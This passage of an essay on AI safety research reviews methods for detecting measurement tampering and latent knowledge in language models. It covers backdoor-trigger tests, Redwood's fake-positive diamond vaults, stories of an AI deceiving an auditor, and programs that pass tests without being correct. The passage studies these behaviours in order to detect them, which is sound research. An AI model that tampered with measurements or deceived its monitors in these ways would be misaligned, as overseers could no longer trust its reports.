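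Johnston and colleagues based one of the methods on a human concept, training a probe to tell common misconceptions from correct statements and then using it to look for Bob. It averaged only 0.642 on Mistral, well below most detectors that used no such concept. This is weak evidence for doing without translation, because Bob's made-up rules are not much like common misconceptions.

### From AUROC to missed thefts

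AUROC measures how well a detector ranks inputs, but an operator also has to choose a threshold. As a rough guide, suppose the scores of normal and anomalous inputs form two bell curves of equal width, and the operator accepts false alarms on 1% of normal inputs. A detector then catches about 50% of anomalies if its AUROC is 0.95, about 20% if it is 0.85, and about 9% if it is 0.76. The invented vault detector, which caught 99% of tampering with 1% false alarms, would need an AUROC of about 0.9995. Several detectors reached that level on arithmetic, but none did on sentiment or science questions.

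Even a perfect ranking may not provide a usable threshold. Mallen and colleagues compare Bob's hard questions with Alice's hard questions, but they fit the Gaussian to Alice's easy ones. If all hard questions are far from the easy ones and Bob's are slightly further, the AUROC can be 1 while any threshold chosen from the trusted set flags every hard question. They acknowledge that this may make it difficult to choose a threshold.

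The shift is visible in some of the data. For the population questions, EleutherAI plotted the activations of Mistral's 16th layer along the directions in which they vary most. The first direction separated normal from anomalous questions, and the second separated the trusted questions from normal test questions. This second difference may reflect only the size of the city. It is a very mild form of the harmless novelty problem, and AUROC does not penalize it.

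### A diamond in a Python list

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used a setup closer to the vault scenario. One of its four datasets consists of short Python programs in which the vault is a list that initially contains a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" each run some code, and the program then takes three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault.

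In one example, the protector rewrites the vault so that it always reports the right shine and prints "Diamond", and adds a rock as hard as a diamond. The robber then removes the diamond. All three measurements still look right, so this case is a *fake positive*. A case where the measurements look right and the diamond is there is a *real positive*. The trusted set uses only 29 simple kinds of action that cannot cause fakes, while the untrusted set also draws on 76 other kinds.

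The other datasets contain stories in which an AI may deceive an auditor about its profits, texts that a model has edited under complicated conditions, and programs that may pass their tests without being correct. For each dataset, Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements, then looked for a way to score real positives above fake ones without correct labels for the untrusted set.

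Two of their techniques are directly relevant to anomaly detection. "Dirtiness probing" trains a probe to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fakes will look less like the trusted examples than real positives do. The other trains a probe to tell trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements contradict each other, then applies it to cases where all the measurements look good. Like ARC's later idea, this uses half-finished tampering as a clue, but the failed attempts are already in the data, so nobody has to create them by deleting actions from a plan.

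The search for contradictions worked best on the stories, though far from perfectly, and it clearly beat the simple baselines on the edited texts. Dirtiness probing also beat the baselines on both. On the Python vaults, four techniques beat the baselines, even when the researchers obfuscated the code. It is unclear by how much, because according to the text none came close to a probe with correct labels, but according to a summary table all four did. On the programs with tests, no technique made much progress, and the simple baselines did better than the probes. Performance was low even with correct labels, so the model may not have known which programs were correct.

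The Python test also leaves out programs in which the diamond is safe but some measurement would have looked good without it. A detector of diamonds and a detector of tampering should give different answers on these programs. They made up half of the data that Roger and colleagues generated. The researchers kept them for training but removed them from the test, reasoning that either kind of detector would take away an AI's incentive to tamper. The results therefore don't show which kind of detector a technique had found.

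According to *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (2024), a forum post by researchers in the area, Redwood had no concrete plans to follow this up. The researchers knew of very few people working on such experiments. The models in all these tests are small by current standards. Detection was worse on Llama than on the less capable Mistral, but two models are not enough to establish a trend.

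### How much a model can put into words

The case for a detector is strongest if a model represents much of what it knows in ways that people cannot put into words. A relevant study comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) borrows the idea of a global workspace from neuroscience, where it refers to the small part of the brain's activity that a person can report and deliberately reason with.

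MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) summarises a method called the Jacobian lens, which identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words by measuring how an activation affects the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts. The researchers call the set of these concepts the J-space. The model can report them and reason flexibly with them, but most of its processing happens outside the J-space. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), places the J-space in a band of intermediate layers. Mallen and colleagues' probes also transferred best from Alice to Bob in the middle of the network, though this does not show that the probes and the lens read the same representations.

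This supports translation in one respect, because it suggests that current models keep some of their knowledge in a form that maps onto words, which a reporter could use as a starting point. But the lens finds concepts through their effect on the model's output, and a model may be disposed to output something false. If it had learned to describe a scene as a human onlooker would, the J-space could contain the word "diamond" even though the real diamond was gone.

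Human concepts may still be able to describe the processing outside the J-space. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this processing to the brain circuits that adjust posture and control breathing. People cannot report what those circuits are doing by introspection, but physiologists can describe it in ordinary scientific terms. Similarly, a researcher may be able to explain a computation that the model cannot verbalise. The study is evidence that a reporter limited to the J-space would miss a lot, but not that human concepts would fail to describe what it missed.

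A second 2026 preprint, *MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues), appears to offer stronger support for translation, but its algorithm takes the correct answer as one of its inputs. The paper claims to recover hidden knowledge by locating features that represent the right answer, checking that they influence the output, and then amplifying them. It reports an average accuracy of 84.7%, against 78.5% for contrast-consistent search. Because the algorithm looks for features that make the supplied answer more likely and then strengthens them, a high score does not show that it could find an answer nobody had given it.

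The paper's figures are also inconsistent. The six accuracies in the main results table average 83.4%, and those for contrast-consistent search average 74.0%. The paper reports a 34% cut in false positives compared with direct probing, but a fall from 28.4% to 12.7% is a 55% cut. The results should be treated as weak evidence until someone reproduces them.

### Why nobody has tested an alien ontology

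All the models in these experiments share at least some of our concepts. Bob's rules fit in a sentence because people wrote them, and the Python programs have classes called "Diamond" and "Vault". The models were also trained on large amounts of human text, which favors representing the world in human terms. Mallen and colleagues note that their models generally cannot produce output that people would find hard to evaluate. ARC similarly wrote in 2022 that existing models pose hard anomaly detection problems but no hard instances of ELK.

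A better experiment is difficult to design. Researchers can score a detector only if they know which inputs are anomalous, and they usually know this because they understand the case. *Concrete empirical research projects* warns that every benchmark with known answers might therefore represent realistic cases poorly. The post also notes that there is no accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism, so the answers rest on intuition. A commenter on the post suggests testing detectors on a prompt that makes a model answer "170" to any sum. But when the correct answer is 170, it's hard to know how much the prompt contributed to the model's answer.

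ARC proposed a series of tests that would get closer. In the simplest, an attacker trains a model to behave normally on clean data and to produce large outputs when the input contains a hidden trigger. The defender sees an input and must tell whether the trigger caused the output. The test is much harder if the defender has to commit to a method before the attacker designs the trigger. The quirky models are an easy version of this test, with a person's name as the trigger.

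A more natural test would use differences in mechanism that already exist in a language model. When a character in a story gets a fact wrong, the model may not know the fact, or it may be treating the character as someone who doesn't. When a story has one event at 12:03 and another at 12:04, the model may treat the second as coming a minute after the first, or as having been due almost exactly 24 hours later. Researchers would not have to plant the second mechanism, but they would still have to find out which one was at work. In 2024, *Concrete empirical research projects* still listed a benchmark of this kind as a project to be done.

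ARC's toy worlds, the grid with a robber and the Game of Life with gliders, avoid part of the difficulty because the experimenters can see every cell and so always know what happened. A model trained on raw cells would also have no human text to learn our concepts from. Of all the proposals, these come closest to testing a model with a foreign ontology on questions whose answers are known, although ARC expected both tasks to be easy for an ordinary reporter.

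It is not clear that anyone has run these experiments. ARC's 2022 post only proposes the tasks, and *Concrete empirical research projects* says that ARC's experiments took place in very toy settings, without naming the settings. Separating one glider from two would not be enough to show that a detector can replace translation. The model's representation of a glider would also have to be complicated enough that a reporter trained on the easy cases fails on the hard ones, while the detector still gets them right without using the concept of a glider.
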